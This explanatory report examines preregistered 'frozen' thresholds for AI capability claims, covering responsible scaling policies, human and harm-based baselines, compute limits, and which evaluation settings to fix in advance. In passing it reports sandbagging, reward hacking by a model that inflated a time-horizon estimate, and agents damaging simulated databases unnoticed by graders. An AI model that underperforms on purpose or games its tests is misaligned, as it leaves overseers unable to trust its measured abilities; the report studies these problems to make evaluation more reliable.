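# Frozen-Threshold Tests of AI Capability Claims

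## What a frozen-threshold test is and why the line is fixed first

A frozen-threshold test checks a claim about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Before testing the model, the people responsible write down a score, or other measurable result, that will count as showing the ability. They then run the test, compare the result with what they wrote, and hold later models to the same threshold. The term is descriptive rather than established. Scientists would recognise the practice as a preregistered pass mark, while AI companies write about capability thresholds and policy researchers write about if-then commitments.

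A capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Checking these claims matters because people act on them. A company may release a model or hold it back based on a claim such as "this model can do the work of a junior programmer" or "no current model can guide a novice through building a weapon". Nobody could check either claim as worded, because both leave out which tasks count, how well the model must do them, what tools it may use, and how many failures are allowed.

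### The five parts of a test

A complete test answers those questions in five parts: the claim, the measure, the line, the conditions of testing and the decision rule. All five appear in the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The RSP is a voluntary policy that links dangerous abilities to safeguards, and its first version took effect in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023).

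Anthropic wanted a warning before any model became able to copy itself and survive on the internet without human help. The claim under test was that a model showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability". The measure was a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as adding an administrator's page to an open-source web program. The line was 50% of the tasks, and the decision rule counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Under the test conditions, the model got a command prompt with an internet connection, about $1,000 of computing per attempt and no clarification from the human operator. Anthropic also committed to using the best techniques it knew for drawing out a model's ability, which researchers call elicitation.

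Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, so readers can't judge the test's difficulty from the 50% line alone. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task would average 10%, far below the line. But if the tries are independent, its chance of passing any one task under Anthropic's rule is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of passing the required three of five tasks is about 77%. Anthropic made the rule lenient deliberately, reasoning that a developer could easily improve a model that already succeeds one time in ten.

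Test conditions can change a verdict just as much. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how OpenAI reported the persuasive power of GPT-4o. Against thresholds that OpenAI had preregistered, the model's voice rated as low risk, while its text "marginally" crossed into medium risk. The public scorecard listed only "Medium".

Anthropic's 2023 test had all five parts, but it was not frozen. The company described its five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change substantially. The threshold was half of those tasks, so changing them would also change the threshold.

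### A threshold in words and a threshold in numbers

"Early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" is a capability threshold, a level of ability described in words that is supposed to trigger some response. People care about this level of ability but can't measure it directly, so they use an evaluation threshold in its place, which is a measured result such as "half the tasks passed." In the rest of this report, "the line" means the evaluation threshold.

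There can be a wide gap between what a test measures and the capability in question. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) considers a model that could coach an amateur in making a chemical or biological weapon. A decisive experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined amateurs the model and basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their results with those of a control group without the model. A laboratory study with a harmless substitute for the dangerous agent comes closest, but is slow and expensive. Most testing at the time used questions about chemistry and biology, which were much cheaper. A model that does badly on the questions would probably be a poor adviser, but an amateur advised by a model that does well may still fail in the laboratory for reasons the questions don't cover.

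Passing or failing the test is evidence about the capability claim, but it can mislead in either direction. A model may pass because its training data contained similar tasks and it has memorised the answers. It may fail because the testers wrote poor prompts or withheld a tool that a real user would have. Scores record performance, which is showing an ability on a given occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates this from competence, which is having the ability.

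Developers define capability thresholds in different ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which included capability thresholds. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds to stay flexible while understanding of these risks is still immature. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. A qualitative threshold remains usable when a particular test goes out of date, but people can dispute whether any given result meets it. A benchmark score settles whether a model crossed the threshold but may not show how dangerous the model is. A usable test needs both a qualitative description of the capability and a benchmark score, with a written reason for thinking that the score indicates the capability.

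### Why the line comes first

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can do the routine work of a software team. It picks 100 programming tasks and sets the line at 75%. Three generations of its model score 41%, 63% and 78%, so the third requires the safeguards. After seeing the 78%, the developer decides that 75% was too lenient and that 85% would better indicate the ability. No model has reached the new line, so the developer can delay the safeguards even though the third model hasn't changed.

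The argument for 85% may be a good one, but an outsider cannot tell a good argument made late from an excuse, and there is nearly always some case for a slightly higher or lower line. The developer has a reason to avoid crossing the line, since safeguards cost money and delay releases. Others could move the line for their own reasons after seeing the same three scores. A promoter who wants to announce a breakthrough could settle on 60% after seeing the second generation's 63%, and date the breakthrough one generation early. A sceptic who agreed to 75% beforehand could respond to the 78% by claiming that real competence begins at 85%, then raise the line again when a later model scores 86%.

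Fixing the threshold alone is not enough, because changing the tasks afterwards can also change the result. The third model solved 78 of the 100 tasks. If the developer later removes thirteen of those as too easy to be informative, the score becomes 65 out of 87, or 74.7%, and the model no longer crosses the threshold. If the promoter removes sixteen tasks that the second model failed as badly worded, that model's score becomes 63 out of 84, which is exactly 75%. Freezing therefore has to cover all five parts of the test.

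None of this requires bad faith. Psychologists and medical researchers met the same problem earlier and responded with preregistration, in which they deposit their question and analysis plan in a public registry before they see any outcome. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) traces the need for this to hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result more predictable once one knows it. In the paper's example, a researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, finds that one improved, and treats that one as the relevant test. "AI will soon be able to do software engineering" similarly leaves open which measure counts. The paper cites a sharp drop in positive results in a sample of clinical trials once researchers had to register their main outcomes in advance, but it concedes that experimental proof of better reproducibility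 is still lacking.

When a doctor registers a trial, the patients' results do not exist yet, but an AI tester can privately run a released model a hundred times, see what it scores, and then "preregister" a line that suits those scores. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tried this on tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, a model had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a batch from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so if it flagged a large number, the result had to be false. They tried eleven ways of wording and configuring the task, and in March 2026 they registered everything, including the rate that would count as a false effect. Seven configurations had produced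 a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on the next model.

The experiment gives an idea of how much of a result can come from tuning the test to one model, though it covered only seven cases and labelling text is a different task from measuring ability. It also suggests that an outside tester should record the line before the model is released. A developer can test its own model long before release, so it needs to record its line before it has any internal scores.

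Some testers now make the record hard to alter unnoticed. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) put the prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts into a file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits a single character. Zhang's rule for correcting flaws is to issue a new version and keep the old one unchanged. Freezing in this sense allows corrections as long as everyone can see them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests that includes both the thresholds and decision rules set in advance and any deviations from the plan.

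*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI capability, deviated slightly from its registered plan. The plan counted a model as affordable if it cost no more than ten times as much as the cheapest model in the top tier. Prices within that tier turned out to vary by less than a factor of ten, so every model in it would have qualified. The audit uses a different baseline, reports the change, and states that no result depends on it.

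### If-then commitments

The practice took hold in AI through safety policy. In September 2023 the nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, and Anthropic adopted its own version the same month. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the general form, a conditional promise that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place.

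The scheme's appeal was partly political. METR meant it to suit both people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry, because development stops only where tests find a dangerous ability. This compromise depends on the line staying fixed. Someone who wanted safeguards today but agreed to wait until a model scored 75% gets nothing in return if the line moves to 85% when a model scores 78%.

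Sixteen companies promised policies like these at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and regulators have since adopted parts of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is a modest demand for freezing, since developers must describe a danger level before they have a model that reaches it. Companies do not always keep their own wording fixed, however, and Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds more than once.

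### Ruling in, ruling out and comparing generations

Testers use a fixed line to show that a model has reached the threshold (rule-in), to show that it has not (rule-out), or to compare generations of models. Comparing generations requires no verdict about the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one they have already judged safe to release. In the invented case, someone who thinks the 75% line is meaningless can still learn from the rise from 41% to 78%, provided that the tests were alike.

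Ruling a capability in is easier than ruling it out. If a model completes a task, evaluators only need to exclude luck and memorised answers. A failure has many more possible explanations. The prompt may have been clumsy, or the model may have lacked a tool or run out of time. The Frontier Model Forum report adds refusals, where a model trained to decline dangerous requests scores low on a test of dangerous knowledge, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A capable model can also fail by chance. The model from Anthropic's test that succeeds on one try in ten will fail all ten tries about 35% of the time.

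Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound" what AI models can do, and later work has not solved the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) concludes more generally, on theoretical grounds, that observing a model's behaviour gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound unless the model cooperates.

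Developers can build a case that a model falls short of a dangerous ability. They can test it on tasks easier than the ability they fear, since a model that fails the easy version is unlikely to manage the hard one. They can also leave a margin between the threshold and the dangerous level. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to set its thresholds a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. If the estimates held, a model just under the threshold at one test could be scaled up fourfold before the next and still fall short of that level.

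Failing an easy task can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing it doesn't show that the model has the capability, because the task is easier than the real thing. Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company's finding that "clearly ruling out" the risk was not possible. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was dangerous, only that it was close enough that "we can't rule it out".

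Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The same evidence would not have led to any action under a rule that required action only after the capability was ruled in. The decision rule therefore has to state, before the test, what happens if the capability is neither ruled in nor ruled out.

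## Choosing the measure and setting the line

A decision rule needs a test and a threshold score. Developers and researchers have based thresholds on human performance, estimates of the harm a model could do, the demands of a job, and a preference for round numbers. Many published thresholds mix these. Anthropic, for example, combines a human baseline with a round number when it tests whether a model helps people work out how to make a biological weapon. It compares people who have the model with people who don't, and sets the threshold at twice the score of those without it.

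### Picking a test that can carry a line

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to design lines that several companies could share. They wanted tests with room above current scores, results confirmed by people outside the developer, and tasks close to the actual danger. They found few tests of cyberattack ability that met all of these conditions. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because the best models already score about 93%. Any line on Cybench would have to sit in the remaining seven points, where a handful of faulty puzzles could determine whether a model crossed it.

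Scores on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce real software flaws, depend heavily on the version used. OpenAI reported 81.8% for its model GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using a private harness (the software around the model during the test). On the full public set of 1,507 tasks, the best success rate that Anterola and colleagues found was about 20%. They kept the public version as a candidate and dropped OpenAI's because nobody could place other companies' models on the same scale. A line of "50% on CyberGym" would therefore mean little unless it specified the task set and the harness.

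The preferred measure is a simulated corporate network in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack. The test closely resembles the feared real-world attack. Britain's AI Security Institute has run it on successive models, and no model had finished it before 2026. No independent group had yet replicated the results.

### Human baselines

A line set at a human score is the easiest to explain, and nobody has to defend an abstract percentage. On a test of practical virology knowledge built by the biosecurity group SecureBio, experts average about 22%, so a model that scores 22% has done about as well as the average expert.

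Matching experts on a test may not mean matching them at work. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored about 30% on the virology test and so would have crossed the expert threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare that score with a RAND experiment from the same year, in which teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. By spring 2026 the best score on the virology test had reached about 52%, more than twice the expert average, but Anterola and colleagues still would not treat it as a trigger.

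A human baseline also depends on which humans are chosen for comparison. On a biological sequence-design test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants. The model would have passed a threshold set at the median but might not have passed one set at the best participant's score, and either threshold could be called "human level".

Testers can instead measure how much the model helps people. The Frontier Model Forum describes comparing novices with and without a model on a simulated sequence of attack steps. This measure is closer to the harm, but a line set at a multiple of the unaided group's score depends on who is in that group. If the unaided novices score 25%, a line at twice their score is 50%. If better-trained recruits score 40% unaided, the line rises to 80%, and if they score 55%, it would be 110%, which is impossible to reach.

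The unaided group can also change over the years, since search engines and free software improve. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy linking abilities to safeguards, addresses this in its High threshold for biological risk by measuring a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed comparison year keeps the line from rising just because everyone already has a fairly capable chatbot. But it also gets harder to test against, because 2021 conditions cannot easily be recreated for people recruited in 2026.

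### Working backwards from harm

A line can also start from the damage that people are willing to tolerate. For each route by which someone might misuse a model, Anterola and colleagues write:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this once with the model in the world and once without it. The difference, summed over all the routes, is the harm due to the model. Setting a line means fixing the tolerated difference and solving for the probability of success.

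If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each successful attack causes $10 million of damage, raising the success rate by one percentage point adds 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million of damage a year. If $100 million is also the largest tolerated increase, the line belongs at the test score that corresponds to a one-point rise in the success rate, say from 2% to 3%.

This calculation holds the number of attempts fixed, but a model may well change that number. If easy access to the model doubles attempts to 2,000 while success stays at 2%, yearly harm rises from $200 million to $400 million. The extra $200 million is twice the tolerated amount, although no attacker has become more skilful. Errors in the estimates also affect the permitted rise in the success rate. If each success causes $100 million in damage instead of $10 million, the permitted rise shrinks to a tenth of a percentage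 point.

One advantage of the method is that everyone can see the assumptions and argue about them one at a time. It can also account for how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through the developer's servers. The factor is lower for vetted customers and can be higher when anyone may download the model and strip out its safeguards. Under their central estimates, public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to roughly 1.5% of its level under public access.

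The authors acknowledge that those dollar figures are shaky. The calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose the exposure factors themselves. They count no benefit from defenders using AI, although about 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of mostly small ones.

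The paper does not take its final cyber line from the formula. It proposes extra safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step attack even once within a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The paper argues that a line between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a success rate of, say, 5%, because someone would have to justify choosing 5% over 4% or 6%. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both would have crossed the proposed line. Several models released a few months earlier had not completed it in any of their tries. Under the companies' own policies, only GPT-5.5 triggered anything, because Anthropic, which made Mythos Preview, had no cyber threshold.

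The result of a yes-or-no test still depends on the number of tries and the token budget. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of at least one completion in ten tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 99% chance in a hundred. Success also rises with the token budget, with no plateau so far, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens may succeed with more. The paper therefore calls for testers to fix both in advance. It also states the rule as a lower confidence bound above zero, but with the method it names, a single completion always meets that rule.

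### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method for biological weapons but did not set a line. Cybercrime leaves a record of breaches and losses that researchers can use to correct a wrong estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate for a whole attack, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each term and give a range, but they have no record to check their estimates against.

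The authors looked for a test that current models had not saturated, that several groups had validated, and that covered the whole path from planning to release, but they found none. Models have saturated the written questions about planning. They can still improve on the virology test, but it covers only one stage. Anthropic's trials, in which people work on the problem with and without a model, come closest to covering the full path, but only Anthropic runs them and outsiders cannot repeat them.

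Stages matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying out the physical work once they have one. Their overall chance of success is 0.2%. With a model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the overall chance becomes 0.8%, and even with a model that guarantees a sound plan, it reaches only 1%. A large gain on a knowledge test can therefore leave most of the difficulty in place. This is limited reassurance, because the overall chance in the example still quadruples, there may be several ways around a hard stage, and laboratory automation is lowering some of the physical barriers.

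The authors therefore specified a line for future use. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and uncertainty. The line would be a preregistered increase in the chance of success, such as a doubling, and the help would have to come at the hard physical stages. These expert estimates do not exist yet, so a developer who wants a biological line today has to use an indirect test and admit that its link to harm is a judgment.

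### Calibrating to a job

Anthropic judges a model's ability to do AI research by asking whether it could do the work of the company's own researchers. Until early 2026, the evidence was thin. METR (2026) recounts that models had saturated Anthropic's automated tests, and that the company's judgment that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded that readers could learn little from the survey because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and it is hard to get calibrated answers from people about how much AI helps them.

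CoBench, which Anthropic introduced in its August 2026 risk report, replaces opinion with a score. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gives a model problems from its own work that have since been solved and asks it to find the root cause of each. The company takes a score of 85% to indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%.

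The test is useful because its tasks came from researchers' work, so nobody had to guess whether they resemble research. Their known solutions also make marking possible. But besides diagnosing problems, researchers choose which questions to pursue and decide when to drop an idea. The test also leaves out problems nobody could solve, because every task needs a known solution. An 85% score on diagnosis supports a claim about replacing staff only if the AI improves as much at the other parts of the job.

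Anthropic also left out the tasks that Mythos Preview already did reliably. This is reasonable because tasks that every strong model solves are no use for comparing those models, but it changes what 85% means. Mowshowitz does not give the share removed, so the table below shows the effect of two invented shares, assuming that every model would solve all of the removed tasks.

| | Score on CoBench | Score on the full set if 40% of tasks were removed | Score on the full set if 70% were removed |
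|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 70.2% | 85.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 77.7% | 88.8% |
| The line | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.5% |

If Anthropic removed 70% of the tasks, all of these models would score above 85% on the original set, but none comes near 85% on the filtered set. Neither threshold is wrong, and the filtered one, which requires a model to solve most of the hard tasks that remain, may well be the right requirement for replacing a whole research staff. But "85% of our researchers' problems" and "85% of the problems our best model found difficult" are different claims, and a reader who sees only the number could easily confuse them.

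Filtering out tasks that one model solves also biases comparisons against that model. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them in common. If the 60 tasks that the first model solves are removed, it scores zero on the rest, while the second model solves 20 of the remaining 40, or 50%. Anthropic removed only tasks that Mythos Preview did reliably, so the effect on CoBench must be smaller, but part of Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview could come from the selection. Its 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is less exposed to this bias, since Anthropic did not filter by Mythos 5's results. A cleaner procedure would select tasks using a model that is not in the comparison.

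Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so 62.8% can't be read as roughly three quarters of the way to 85%. The last ten points may take longer than the previous thirty, or a single new technique may deliver them all at once. The choice of scale also affects how large an improvement looks. Model 2 looked like a much bigger step on CoBench than on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. On that index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz puts at about a month of progress.

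Outsiders cannot check a line calibrated to a company's own jobs, because the tasks that make it realistic are also trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

### Round numbers and the two-month proposal

Some lines, such as Anthropic's "2×" for biological help, have almost no derivation. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that these figures came from small samples and that Anthropic gave no margin of error. The danger doesn't change between 1.97 and 2.00, and a line at 1.9 or 2.5 would be just as justified.

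Arbitrary thresholds such as 50% or a doubling still invite less suspicion than more specific ones. If a developer announces a line of 73.5%, an outsider may wonder whether the developer chose it to stay above some internal result. People who disagree about the risk can also often settle on a round number without first agreeing on a model of harm, though the number has authority only because it was fixed in advance.

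OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement, called Critical, refers to either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a sustained speed-up in AI progress, but the framework names no test for the agent. In 2026, a critic of the policy proposed a replacement under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that a model's 50% time horizon had passed two months. This time horizon, which METR publishes for leading models, is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The critic chose two months by assuming that a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept.

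So the two-month threshold is loosely based on a job. Its author conceded that the figure was somewhat arbitrary, and perhaps too permissive, but defended the decision to commit to a concrete line. That defence is fair, because OpenAI and its critics could argue indefinitely over whether an agent is a superhuman scientist, but they can check whether a measured horizon exceeds two months.

Even this concrete line is ambiguous, because "two months" could mean working time or calendar time. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two calendar months is about 1,460, roughly four times as long. That difference is two doublings, so at the critic's assumed doubling time of three and a half months, a model would reach the calendar-time threshold about seven months after the working-time one. METR's measure suggests working time, but the commitment would have to specify it.

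The horizon is also hard to measure. Timing skilled people once on each of 50 two-month tasks would take about 17,500 hours of labour, or nearly nine years of one person's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) warns that abilities relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. If the line is set far above the longest available tasks, testers may be unable to tell when a model has reached it.

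### Lines that are necessary, and lines that are sufficient

A line is necessary if no model could have the feared ability without crossing it, and sufficient if any model that crosses it has the ability. A model's failure to cross a necessary line helps to rule the ability out, while crossing a sufficient line helps to rule it in. People make mistakes when they use a necessary line to rule the ability in or a sufficient line to rule it out.

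A high score on a biology knowledge test is close to necessary for crossing a capability threshold but far from sufficient, because the questions don't cover everything that laboratory work requires. Anterola and colleagues therefore call expert-level scores "a precondition here, not a trigger". Anthropic likewise described Mythos Preview's strong result on the sequence-design test as necessary but not sufficient for its upper biological threshold.

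A model that could replace a company's research staff would almost certainly speed up AI development, which is the danger behind the threshold. But research could speed up a great deal even if most of the staff were still needed. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for arguing from the absence of full automation and overlooking substantial acceleration before that point. Similarly, a CoBench score of 62.8% is evidence that Model 2 cannot replace Anthropic's researchers, but it is much weaker evidence about how far Model 2 speeds them up.

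Cyberattacks are another case. Finishing the 32-step attack shows that a model can carry out a long intrusion, at least on a simulated network, but there are other ways to do damage. Anterola and colleagues cite a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That is a serious ability whether or not the same agents could break into a company, so they set separate lines for finding flaws and for carrying out whole attacks.

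When there are several lines, the decision rule has to specify whether a model must cross all of them or just one. Suppose three independent tests each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. A rule that requires all three catches 73% of the dangerous models and flags fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. A rule that requires only one catches 99.9% and flags 49%. Real tests are not fully independent, so the differences would be smaller. Still, a developer can make a policy far more lenient by changing "or" to "and", without changing any threshold.

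### Training compute, a fixed number with a changing meaning

Regulators often prefer a threshold that doesn't require testing a model's abilities. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, seems well suited because a developer can estimate it before training starts, the model cannot underperform on it, and it has no maximum score. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

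Training compute worked as a proxy for capability because more capable models generally took more compute. But as training methods improve, the same ability takes less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below the threshold.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations, a threshold regulators chose to single out the most powerful models. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text, and considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring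 large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Even so, the threshold now misses some of the most powerful models, although it has not changed. Anthropic's 2023 policy guarded against this by counting effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, but the adjustment is an estimate and is less simple than counting operations.

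In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a basis for shared limits. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so a lower figure means a better model. Both better methods and extra compute lower it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it a clear improvement on compute because it also reflects better methods. Under Pachocki's plan, each developer would commit not to pass a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

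Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ widely in what they can do. If developers froze a limit on loss today and kept improving reinforcement learning, the limit's meaning would change, much as it did for 10²⁶. Pachocki's plan calls for other measurements alongside loss, and at least one of them would have to test the finished model.

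## What to freeze and what to let improve

Removing tasks is only one way to change a verdict without moving the line. The score also depends on how testers mark the answers, how long they let the model work, what software they run it in and which runs they count. The table lists eight things to write down along with the line. For each, it gives one change that could push a model over the line and one that could keep it under.

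| What to freeze | A change that could produce a crossing | A change that could hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Removing tasks the model failed, as badly worded | Removing tasks the model passed, as too easy |
| Grader and its version | Accepting partly correct answers | Rejecting correct answers in the wrong format |
| Exclusions | Discarding runs that crashed | Counting crashes in the testing software as failures |
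| Number of attempts | Keeping the best of several tries | Requiring success on every try |
| Harness | Adding memory or tools | Taking them away |
| Token and time budget | Letting the model work longer | Cutting it off sooner |
| Model snapshot | Testing a stronger version than the one on sale | Testing an older or compressed version |
| Decision rule | Comparing the top of the margin of error with the line | Comparing the bottom |

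Testers can have good reasons for any of these changes, and some happen by accident. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 runs, fails 20 and crashes in the other 10. Its score is 70% if the testers count crashes as failures and 77.8% (70 of 90) if they discard them, so the choice determines whether the model passes a 75% threshold. Either rule is defensible if the testers choose it before testing.

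Marking can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by reward hacking, which means using shortcuts that the task designers never intended. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The model would have met an eight-hour threshold before the review but not after it.

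Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found a similar gap between two graders. Khurdi gave AI agents jobs in simulated customer-service and IT databases, then compared each database before and after to check for damage. In one job, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before making a risky change. Three of the models caused damage in 20 runs of this job. The simulation's built-in automatic checks marked 18 of those runs as successes because they looked only for the specific actions the job prohibited, and the damage was elsewhere in the database.

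When a run ended in an error, the same simulation software silently gave the model another attempt with a fresh random seed and kept only the last result. If a model succeeds in 60% of runs and every failure ends in an error, one retry raises its recorded success rate to 84% (1 − 0.4²), enough to cross a 75% threshold. Khurdi switched the retries off and added a check that raises an alarm if an update changes the setting. The logs also showed an output limit of 16,384 tokens, but the software never read that setting, and the real limit was 4,096.

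A model's name does not fully identify what the testers ran, because developers update models behind an unchanged name and companies that host open models may compress them to save money. Khurdi saw damage rates vary with the hosting company, though the data could not separate the host's effect from other causes. Khurdi's main tests used one fixed host for each model. In the parallel-worlds physics study, Zhang used a program that compared the model identifier returned after every call with the registered one and stopped the test if they differed.

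### Making the freeze checkable

Zhang's study also shows what outsiders need to check a freeze. Three models had to work out the laws of unfamiliar physical worlds from everyday descriptions of what happens there. In one world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Marking the answers took judgement, and anyone could have loosened a criterion by rewording it slightly. So Zhang wrote the hash of the registered file into the file's own header and tagged that version in the project's change history. Whenever someone tried to change the project, a program recomputed the hash and rejected the change if it no longer matched the one in the header.

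Zhang calls this irreversible preregistration, which is a little too strong. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not when that was. Someone who controls the project can also write a new file, compute a new hash and, with more effort, rewrite the change history. The record is much harder to dispute if an outsider holds a copy of the hash, for example because the tester published it before the model's release.

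Zhang had two language models from different companies mark the answers separately, using the same registered criteria. If they disagreed on more than 25% of the answers in any world, a person had to settle the disputed cases before Zhang released the results. The 25% threshold was also registered, so nobody could decide after seeing the results whether to require a human check. The human check doesn't catch mistakes that both judges make, since the person sees only the disputed cases. The judges were versions of Claude and GPT, as were two of the three models being tested.

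Hashes also let testers commit to tasks while keeping them secret, or held out, to guard against memorised answers. Testers publish the hash before the test and the tasks afterwards, so readers can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody swapped a task.

Tasks used to test a commercial model are hard to keep completely secret because they have to pass through the developer's servers. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but still calls the tasks "semi-private" because some may leak over time. It also compares scores on these tasks with scores on its public ones. When outside teams submit open-source systems for its newest test, it accepts a score only if the two results are within 15 percentage points.

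### When something breaks after the freeze

Testers often find bugs in their software only once the real test is under way. Khurdi planned for this by splitting the models into groups. Four were development models, which Khurdi could use freely to build and debug the test. Three more were held out, so nobody could run them on even a single task until the final campaign. Before that campaign, Khurdi tagged the frozen state of the harness, the grader, the statistical methods and the tasks. If Khurdi fixed anything in the harness after a held-out model had run, that model lost its held-out status and that part of the study had to start again with a fresh model.

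The rule is strict because people look harder for bugs when a result surprises them. A tester who expected a high score and sees a low one will search the harness for faults, while a tester who sees the expected score will probably move on. Even if every fix is correct, the final result will lean towards what the tester expected.

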